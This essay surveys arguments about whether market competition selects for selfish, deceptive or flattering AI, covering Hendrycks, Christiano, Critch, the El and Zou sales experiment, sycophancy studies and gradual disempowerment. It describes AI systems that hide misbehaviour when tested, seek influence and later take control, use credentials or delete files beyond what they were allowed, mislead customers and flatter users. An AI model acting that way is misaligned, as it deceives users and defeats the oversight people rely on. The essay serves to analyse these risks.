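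Hendrycks doubts that the causes of cooperation among animals would make AI systems kind to people. Animals help relatives, but we aren't related to AI. They also help those who can return the favour, which he thinks would protect us only while we have something to offer. These are reasons to doubt that kindness would arise by itself, but they matter less while developers train for it and buyers pay for it.

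### Which selfish systems would sell

Some selfish behaviour benefits the buyer at other people's expense. Hendrycks's agent that breaks the law without getting caught would sell for the same reason as the agent that leaked customers' records. Using such an agent could still be bad business if courts and regulators catch enough offenders. A firm might also worry that an agent willing to deceive tax inspectors is deceiving the firm too.

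Other selfish behaviour harms the buyer. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so tightly integrated into a company's operations that removing it would be a nuisance. The company will probably replace the easy one first. This seems right, and a lot of old accounting software stays in use for the same reason. But buyers can anticipate some of this, and a company that has had trouble with one entangled system may pay more attention to how easily it can replace the next.

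Buyers can't avoid bad traits they can't detect, though, and this is the best part of Hendrycks's case. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, so cars could pass without being clean in normal use. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because people with predatory tendencies mostly behave when others might catch them. Breeders removed aggressive dogs fairly easily because dogs are bad at hiding aggression. An AI system that could tell when its makers were testing it might hide aggression much better than dogs do.

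### Influence-seeking that looks like good service

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already explained how such a system might arise. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. If it happens on a system that understands its situation and seeks influence, that system will score as highly as one that pursues the goal its developers intended, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence.

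Christiano says he doesn't know how often influence-seeking would appear. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

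In a digital labour market, such a system would at first provide good services, make money for its owners and look as harmless as possible. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence. Christiano thinks rooting these systems out depends on having people or tools that understand more than the systems do. If AI does much of the checking, the checkers are subject to the same pressure. The danger comes later, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, when so many automated systems might fail together that people couldn't recover. The influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain by taking control than by continuing to behave.

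Christiano expects customers to be satisfied at this stage, and an honest system would satisfy them too, so customer satisfaction is weak evidence against his account and no evidence for it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* generalises the problem. A system might behave in the way that selection rewards because it wants to be selected, because it wants the influence that selection brings, or because it has a mix of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. Which of these emerges depends on factors other than behaviour, such as which motive is simplest for training to produce.

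Current systems show cruder signs of this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that, on difficult tasks, sometimes use credentials they shouldn't or delete files to succeed, though its author had not often personally seen them overstep in this way. It suggests, speculatively, that these systems seek to appear to have performed well, sometimes at the expense of other aims. Users who notice such behaviour can complain or switch, and it is a long way from a system that waits for a war. But it suggests that training can reward the appearance of success as well as success itself.

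### Processes that outlast the people in them

Christiano's scenario still needs AI systems with the wrong goals. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, describes failures that can't be traced to any single person or machine. A robust agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way no matter who performs each part. Critch thinks wars and economies are obvious examples. In one of his stories, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Competitive pressure to produce keeps the web going, so replacing one company or its managers would make little difference.

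This resembles Alchian's point that survival depends on results, not intentions, and the software company is a small-scale example. Any one reviewer could have insisted on reading every change carefully, but the queue would have grown and someone else, or an AI tool, would have approved the rest.

A reader of Critch's post raised a good objection. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also be fully automated, efficient and part of the same network of trades, so it isn't clear when the company would start using its resources against them. Automation and competition lead to the bad ending only if owners lose control of their companies or the companies harm people who don't own them. Critch's account is most convincing about harm to non-owners, since an AI that faithfully serves shareholders has no instruction to protect anyone else.

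### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks doesn't trust any single safeguard, so he proposes several overlapping ones. Developers could train an AI system to weigh competing moral views by simulating a parliament in which each view has delegates. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions before the system takes them, and build tools to inspect the system's internal workings. AI systems could also cooperate, with human help, to stop any one of them from seizing power, though he admits that they might collude against humans.

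He also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. Boudry and Friederich also point to aviation and, like him, give regulation some of the credit. The two sides are closer on policy than their papers' titles suggest, and differ mainly over what would happen without regulation.

Hendrycks ends with three recommendations. He wants more research on AI safety. He advises against building AI systems that can suffer, and against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, since rights could stop people from removing dangerous ones. He urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". His own argument makes this last recommendation look difficult, because the pressure to defect from such an agreement would be strongest where competition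 is fiercest.

### Cowen's request for a model

Cowen replied to Hendrycks in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He objected that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% but offered a string of verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists and economists would build a model. He also complained that much of the discussion of incentives rested on odd anecdotes, such as one about a dog in Paris that pushed children into the Seine so that it could rescue them and earn a steak.

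Cowen wanted any model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least for a while. People had already moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 for this reason. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, and said he didn't look for ruthlessness when hiring his own. He also wanted the model to include contracts that reward AI systems for results. In standard theory, such a contract can get ideal work from an agent that doesn't mind risk. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat, but people can stop investing in one that shirks altogether.

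The point about contracts is easier to answer. It isn't obvious what a buyer could offer in a contract to an AI worker that has no use for money. The buyer could instead make the developer cover the losses, but only for failures that somebody notices.

Cowen's point about who does the selecting is stronger, and a very simple model shows why. Suppose that 1% of AI workers are self-serving and that they look slightly more productive than the others, so firms make 10% more copies of each one in every generation. The ratio of self-serving workers to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% per generation, so self-serving workers become the majority after 49 generations, or about twelve years if each generation lasts three months.

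Now suppose that buyers and developers catch a share *c* of the self-serving workers in each generation and scrap them. The odds then change by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − *c*), which is less than 1 if *c* is above about 9%, so catching one in ten would be enough to keep them rare. If self-serving workers had a 50% advantage, people would have to catch more than a third of them.

So Hendrycks's conclusion is far from inevitable. But this model assumes that all self-serving workers are equally easy to catch. If a few of them can't be detected, those few still gain on the honest workers by 10% per generation while the checks remove the detectable ones. For a long time, the checks would appear to be working. Economists have since built fuller models, including one by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which firms use AI to help produce more AI.

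### How long people do the choosing

Cowen's claim is explicitly about the early days of AI, and Hendrycks's account also begins with people choosing which systems to use. Since Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion about systems that have gone feral, the dispute is about how long people will keep making that choice and what would stop them.

Boudry and Friederich have in mind a fairly distinct event, such as someone releasing a system that copies itself. Hendrycks thinks people could also lose control through ordinary purchases that each save money. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that AI agents might interview the candidates for their own replacement, in which case people would have given up part of the choice without any system escaping. Speed also matters. Forty-nine generations take twelve years if people train and release each one, but about two days if AI systems produce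 one every hour, as Hendrycks thinks they eventually could.

People still made choices at the company that He and colleagues studied. Managers set the target and paid for the coding tools, and the company decided which changes could be merged without a person's approval. It could have reversed that decision. But to return to its old workload per reviewer, it would have needed about twice as many reviewers or half as many pull requests, and its chief technology officer had asked for more pull requests.

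## The view that markets reward what sells, even when it misleads

While Hendrycks worries about AI systems that stop serving the people who use them, other researchers worry about AI workers that serve their employers well but harm other people. A sales agent whose owner wants to sell more headphones might invent features the headphones don't have. A chatbot might keep its subscribers by telling them they were right to lose their temper. Both could do this without disobeying anyone or having goals of their own. Such systems spread because they sell, and they sell partly because they mislead or flatter people.

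It matters who the AI misleads. If a firm's sales agent misleads customers, the firm gets what it wanted and other people are harmed, as with the agent that leaked customers' records. If a chatbot flatters its subscriber, the buyer is harmed but keeps paying. Researchers at Stanford University have run experiments on both cases.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether training a model to win customers also makes it less honest. The title refers to blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which is about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice things they value.

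El and Zou gave three writing jobs to each of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. For each job, they trained the models on 1,024 items and tested them on a different 1,024.

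Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages. The characters didn't see the product description or article behind the messages, so they couldn't check whether a claim was true.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two pitches for the same product and the audience votes. Training then makes the winning pitch more likely, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the loser. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two pitches. A vote reveals only which pitch won, while the comments may reveal which part of it appealed. For one product, text feedback minimises:

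*L* = −log *p*(*m*\* | *a*) − *λ* Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)

Here *a* is the product description, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two pitches, *m*\* is the winner, *tᵢ* is what character *i* thought, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. The number *λ* sets how much the comments count, and El and Zou set it to 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the pitch is true.

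To measure misbehaviour, El and Zou used a larger model, GPT-4o, to compare each message with its source. It checked sales pitches for misrepresentation, campaign statements for disinformation and populist rhetoric, and social media posts for disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. They ran these checks three times and averaged the results. People also labelled 100 examples by hand, and GPT-4o's labels mostly matched theirs, although it missed four of the ten posts they thought encouraged unsafe behaviour.

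### What the percentages mean

In El and Zou's headline results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains and harms in each pair are measured differently. The gains are percentage points above an even split between a trained model and its untrained version, so a 6.3% gain in sales means the trained model won about 56 contests out of 100. The harms are relative changes from baselines that were often very low. Disinformation on social media rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to about 49 in a test set of 1,024. Deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, from about 23 pitches to about 27.

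Only the social media figures come from a single training run. In sales, the 6.3% gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from Llama after text feedback. In elections, the gain came from Llama but the harms came from Qwen. The full results for misrepresentation and disinformation are more mixed than the headline figures.

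| Job and behaviour | Model and training | Contests won against untrained version | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
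| Elections: disinformation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −14.7% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
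| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139.2% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |

Misbehaviour rose in ten of the twelve rows, a real pattern. But Llama became more engaging on social media while making less up, so competing for attention doesn't have to make a model less truthful. Qwen became more deceptive in sales and gained almost nothing by it.

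The sales result for Llama is also fragile. In two of its three runs, the checker flagged 2.54% of pitches for both the untrained model and the model trained with text feedback. The whole 14.0% rise comes from the other run. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much more robust, since all three runs gave nearly the same figures.

Lying probably doesn't explain most of the gains either. After text feedback, Llama misrepresented products in 0.32 more pitches per hundred and won 5.9 more contests per hundred than an even split. Even if every extra misleading pitch won a contest it would otherwise have lost, those pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. By the same calculation, misleading pitches would explain at most 3.1 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. The rest must come from something the checker didn't flag. Some of it may be livelier writing,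 and some may be puffery. In pitches for a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material, one trained version praised its "high-quality materials", and another called it silicone, which the product description never mentioned. El and Zou considered the phrase about quality a grey area.

So a firm could probably remove the outright falsehoods and keep most of the extra sales. But it might not bother, because the falsehoods do it no harm until a customer or regulator complains. American law already prohibits deceptive selling. OpenAI's systems also rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune one of its models on election material, but the two found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

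### How far a simulated audience can be trusted

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose characters were defined by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence instead of by biography. The trained models won about as often as before, or more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average and populist rhetoric by 19.3%. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and disinformation on social media rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method. The largest headline figure therefore depends on the model, the training method and the audience.

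Human participants also compared sales pitches from Llama after text feedback with pitches from the untrained model. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), they said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. This is close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so the simulated customers were a good guide to which pitch real ones would like. The result doesn't show that people like false pitches, because so few of the pitches contained a falsehood that anyone flagged.

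A simulated customer also never receives the watch case, so it can't discover that the case isn't silicone, send it back, leave a bad review or buy from someone else next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users know things a simulated audience doesn't and might penalise fabrication. But they point out that if people start sending AI agents to shop for them, a simulated customer will be much closer to the real one.

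The experiment shows that training a model on an audience's choices can make it less truthful, even when its instructions forbid lying. A developer trains a model this way when it uses customer feedback, as does a firm that fine-tunes a sales agent on its own sales records.

### People who like being agreed with

In El and Zou's sales experiment, the customers of the AI's user lose. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, instead studied users whom the AI misleads about themselves. They call this social sycophancy. It can involve disagreeing with the user, as when someone admits to doing something wrong and the model assures them they did what was right for them.

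They first measured how common it was in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases. The models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed the harmful or dishonest acts 47% of the time. In an example Cheng gave in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), someone had left their rubbish on the branches of a tree because the park had no bins, and a model replied that they had done the best they could.

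The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts that the forum had condemned. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, they counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which left a median of 885 replies per model to the advice requests and 1,432 to the harmful acts. Models therefore endorsed nearly half of the harmful acts on which they took a clear position, not nearly half of all those put to them. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the results describe models that are now old.

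Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum. Each person read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

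| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the quality of the replies | about 9% to 15% higher | about 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again (first imagined-dispute experiment) | 13% higher | 13% higher |

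People who read a flattering reply also trusted the model more to be competent and honest. Of these people, 50% apologised or admitted fault in the messages they wrote, compared with 75% of those who read a critical reply. A warm, chatty tone made no difference to these judgments. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

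The effects were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, as one might expect when people already have their own view of what happened. Half a point on a seven-point scale of willingness to make amends is still a large change for one conversation.

The most important result for the commercial question is that people said they would return to the model that made them less willing to apologise. Cowen expects customers to cancel when a product lets them down, but these participants didn't think it had. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that they rated the flattering and critical models as equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, points out that many people generally know chatbots flatter, but they may not notice when it happens to them.

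The design probably exaggerates how much flattery helps sales, though. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few advisers who treated clients this way would keep them. In a real market, a flattering model would also compete with tactful, reasonably candid models, and its advantage over those might be much smaller or absent. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral model for comparison. They had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, which is also a problem for developers who want their models to be candid. The study also measured what people said they would do, rather than what they did, such as renewing a subscription.

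### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI had already found that customer feedback can easily produce flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

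OpenAI gave its explanation the next day in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It had meant to make the model's personality feel more intuitive, but had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users adjust the model's behaviour.

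The mechanism resembles El and Zou's experiment, with real people in place of the 20 characters. People liked agreeable replies in the moment, and training made such replies more common. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting a model that flatters.

Some users had still grown attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so many protested that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. The protests show that customers can be loyal to a particular model's manner, and that a company will listen to them. They are weaker evidence that customers want flattery, since people also get used to a tool, and the version they were defending wasn't the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, which suggests that the loyalty of a vocal group doesn't keep a model in service forever.

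### Repeat purchase and reputation

The objection that misleading customers is bad business, because they find out and leave, is right under some conditions. Suppose an honest pitch wins 50 customers and a misleading one wins 56, a gap about the size of Llama's advantage in sales. Each purchase earns the same profit, and customers who discover they were misled never come back.

If customers buy only once, the misleading seller always earns more, with 56 sales to the honest seller's 50. If satisfied customers buy twice, the honest seller makes 100 sales. The misleading seller makes 56 × (2 − *d*), where *d* is the share of its customers who discover the deception after their first purchase. The honest seller earns more if *d* is above about 21%. If satisfied customers buy ten times, the honest seller makes 500 sales and the misleading seller makes 56 × (10 − 9*d*). The honest seller then earns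 more if *d* is above about 12%. Reviews and newspaper stories would lower these thresholds.

Repeat business strongly discourages sellers from misleading customers, even if most customers never notice. A shop selling phone cases to regular customers has good reason not to train its sales agent to lie about what the cases are made of. A campaign three weeks before an election, or a seller that can reopen under another name, has much less to lose by misleading people.

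Flattery is harder to discipline this way, because *d* may be close to zero. A buyer can feel that the watch case isn't silicone, but someone whose chatbot agreed that a friend had treated them badly may never learn what an honest adviser would have said. If the friendship ends, they can blame the friend. Even users who discover the flattery might stay, since some people prefer it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users' preferences may change once flattery becomes visible, much as people stop trusting a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere, but they didn't test this.

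The GPT-4o rollback is the best evidence for the reputation argument. Users complained, and OpenAI reversed the update within days, though doing so was embarrassing. But the flattery they complained about was so crude that people posted examples of it. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before that update, and used its own replies as the flattering ones in their imagined disputes. All four replies sided with someone the forum had condemned. Public embarrassment seems to have removed the most extreme flattery but left much of the ordinary kind in place.

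After the *Science* paper came out, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to recent work on reducing sycophancy but didn't comment directly on the study, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. Reducing sycophancy doesn't seem especially difficult, since Stanford reports that Cheng's team could make a model more critical just by telling it to begin its reply with "wait a minute". If flattery persists, the reason is therefore more likely commercial than technical. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't fix the problem and want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release.

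In comments to KIOS, the computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed compared chatbots with social media, but the comparison is only partly right. A social network funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer, whereas a company that sells a chatbot for a flat monthly fee earns nothing from an extra conversation and has to pay for the computing. The company gains from flattery only if flattered users are more likely to subscribe or stay subscribed. If its chatbot carried advertising, it would also earn more when people stayed longer.

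### Buyers who can check the work

Businesses may be much less tolerant of flattery than people seeking comfort. A firm that asks an agent to review a contract wants to hear about the clause that could ruin it. If the agent says the contract looks excellent, the firm discovers the problem when the clause takes effect, and it bears the loss. False praise is even easier to detect in software, because the user can see when a program doesn't run. For work like this, Cowen's argument that buyers drop models that serve them badly seems broadly right, provided buyers see the failure in time to connect it with the model.

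Firms that buy persuasion can benefit when an AI misleads people. From the buyer's point of view, an agent that writes advertisements or campaign statements works well when the audience believes it, so the buyer may check misleading output carefully and still be delighted with it. Such a firm would reject an agent that deceived the firm's own managers but pay extra for one that deceived everyone else, at least until it faced refunds, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Careful business buyers therefore don't protect the audience, because the audience isn't buying the AI.

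The people Cheng and colleagues studied are both the buyers and the ones misled, and nobody can easily check what they ask for. This is also the case with a lot of personal advice, and perhaps some professional work. The manager who chooses an AI analyst is often the one whose strategy it will assess, and may renew its contract if it finds the strategy sound. The firm's shareholders, who don't read the reports, would prefer a blunter analyst.

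## The view that profit serves people only while it needs them

The arguments so far mostly assume that ordinary people have money to spend. Cowen expects a model that disappoints its customers to lose them, but most customers earn their money by working. If AI workers took over most of that work, a firm could obey every law, deceive nobody and still have less and less reason to make what ordinary people want.

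*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument at length. The argument covers governments and culture as well as the companies in Critch's production web, and it doesn't depend on the influence-seeking systems that worry Christiano.

### Why firms make what people want

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of coffee, which farmers, scientists, logistics workers and baristas supply mostly out of self-interest. The customer can pay for it because the customer also does useful work for somebody. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people.

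People influence this system deliberately when they boycott a company, go on strike or vote for regulation. They also influence it without trying, since bakeries open where people will buy bread and employers have to offer conditions that workers will accept. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never been without it.

They expect AI to weaken both kinds. A calculator replaced arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate, whereas an AI system may be able to do both. AI workers are cheap to copy, and employers don't have to pay them a minimum wage or cover their safety or social security. As firms switch to AI, money that used to go to wages goes to the AI's owners. People then have less to spend, and strikes are less effective because AI can do the strikers' jobs.

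This could happen even if every AI worker obeyed its instructions. A hundred firms could each tell an AI system to cut costs, and each system could do so by replacing staff who are also the other firms' customers.

People may also stop learning skills that AI seems about to make worthless. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes how this could become self-reinforcing. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode performed like the median entrant in coding competitions, and its successor beat 85% of entrants. A student who hears about these results has less reason to learn to code. If enough students give up, the same program might beat 95% of the next cohort without improving, and firms would have more reason to use it. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

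### Poorer, or only less important

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are today but have a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

An invented economy with output worth 100 shows how much the distinction matters. Workers own no capital and earn 60 in wages. The other 40 goes to the owners of capital, which includes the AI systems. AI then takes over most of the work, and wages fall to 10% of output.

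| | Before AI | AI raises output fivefold | AI leaves output unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 450 | 90 |
| Tax on capital income needed to restore workers' old income | none | about 2% | about 56% |
| Tax on capital income needed to restore workers' old share | none | about 56% | about 56% |

The reply that society can share the extra output is therefore strong on living standards, provided output rises a lot. A tax of 2% would leave workers as well off as before, but restoring their old weight as customers would take a tax of 56%, however much the economy grew. These calculations assume that owners keep producing as much when taxed and that necessities don't become more expensive. Workers with 60 to spend would still be poorer if data centres had driven up the price of electricity.

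Losing influence as a customer doesn't seem so bad when it comes to goods that firms can easily make more of. As a market economist might say, a baker will sell bread to anyone who covers the cost of baking it, however rich the other customers are. The loss is more worrying for land and politics, where what matters is having more money than the other side.

### Governments that don't need their citizens

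Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments would have less reason to collect the tax. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A government funded by income tax gains from good schools and fair courts because they make its citizens more productive. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, gains much less from them. Countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

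Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, because tax revenue would come from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. They think AI could be worse than oil, which eventually runs out and still needs some people to extract it.

Drago and Laine's own examples show that much depends on politics. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that a credible threat of revolt had pushed rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and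 its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic, but AI could weaken both the threat of revolt and the power of voters. Carvalho argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because unrest would have stopped their factories, whereas robots don't strike. He also cites research that found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which quelled it. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution has a drawback, because citizens who lived on state payments would depend on the state, while today the state depends on their taxes.

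The comparison with oil has a weakness. A new oil field doesn't make an old one obsolete, but rivals can quickly undercut an AI developer with a cheaper model, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done to OpenAI and Anthropic. Carvalho thinks such competition would greatly reduce model developers' power. Platforms that sell AI applications might still grow very powerful, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the companies that built its infrastructure. Competition between developers would also lower the price of AI without restoring wages. Elites would still have little need for workers, so this part of Carvalho's argument doesn't depend on market concentration.

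At the extreme, Carvalho imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food, make its clothes and clean its house. The family sells nothing and buys little, so it no longer has customers to please, and there are hardly any transactions to tax. It's hard to see this going very far while the robots need chips, metals and spare parts from other people's factories, though he suggests that a small elite might trade these among themselves.

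### Who owns an obedient worker's output

If an AI worker obeys its owner, its earnings belong to that owner, and companies ultimately belong to people. This is a good reply to one of the bleakest possibilities that Kulveit and colleagues raise, an economy devoted almost entirely to calculations that no human understands or wants, because someone would have to choose to pay for them. They also suggest that some AI systems might in effect come to own themselves, but that worry is not about obedient AI.

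Competition between owners could still produce a milder version. Suppose two people start with equal capital and both earn 10% a year. One spends half the return and the other reinvests all of it. After 50 years, the spender's capital has grown about 11 times and the reinvestor's about 117 times, so the reinvestor owns 91% of the total. By then, most of the economy is building more capacity, although every AI worker has done what its owner asked. This is Alchian's point about survival, applied to owners instead of firms. But the spender is 11 times richer than before, and the reinvestor or their heirs may eventually want to spend the money, so the example only supports the claim that spenders lose relative influence.

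Owning capital today may not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. People who own no capital have even less protection.

People may still keep their jobs. Many economists expect AI to destroy some jobs and create others, as earlier technologies did. Even if AI were better than people at everything, computing power would be limited, so firms would use AI where its advantage was greatest and might pay people to do the rest. This is the principle of comparative advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining work would pay enough to live on.

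*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like this one for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues say that such scenarios need no single breakthrough, but the scenarios do need many small advances to add up to AI that can do nearly everything. If progress stopped while people still did a third of the necessary tasks, firms would have to keep hiring them, and those people might be able to charge more.

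### What the figures can show so far

We can't yet learn much about who is right from data on wages and employment. If labour's share of income fell, AI might not be the cause. Carvalho cites research that found American workers' share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression before firms had widely adopted AI.

Good news for workers would be just as hard to interpret. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion. At the software company He and colleagues studied, the number of human reviewers grew even as AI came to write most of the code. That growth fits both the view that AI creates new work for people and the early part of the pessimists' story.

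Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A large shift from income tax to taxes on AI companies would be evidence for their view, but it wouldn't settle whether governments had begun to neglect their citizens, since Norway relies heavily on oil revenue without neglecting its citizens.

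### Whether growth is the problem

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think the problem predates AI. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of rising GDP. They think developers can hardly expect AI to serve human wellbeing if the economy that produces it doesn't. They fear that a future superintelligent system, trained in an economy devoted to endless growth, might also pursue growth and treat people as raw material.

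They would replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one goal to the extreme. They also want caps on the energy or computing that AI uses, and not-for-profit or public ownership of the leading AI companies. They favour specialised tools over agents that make decisions for people. For people who lose their jobs, they prefer guaranteed work in fields such as care and education over a universal basic income, which they think could leave people without a sense of purpose.

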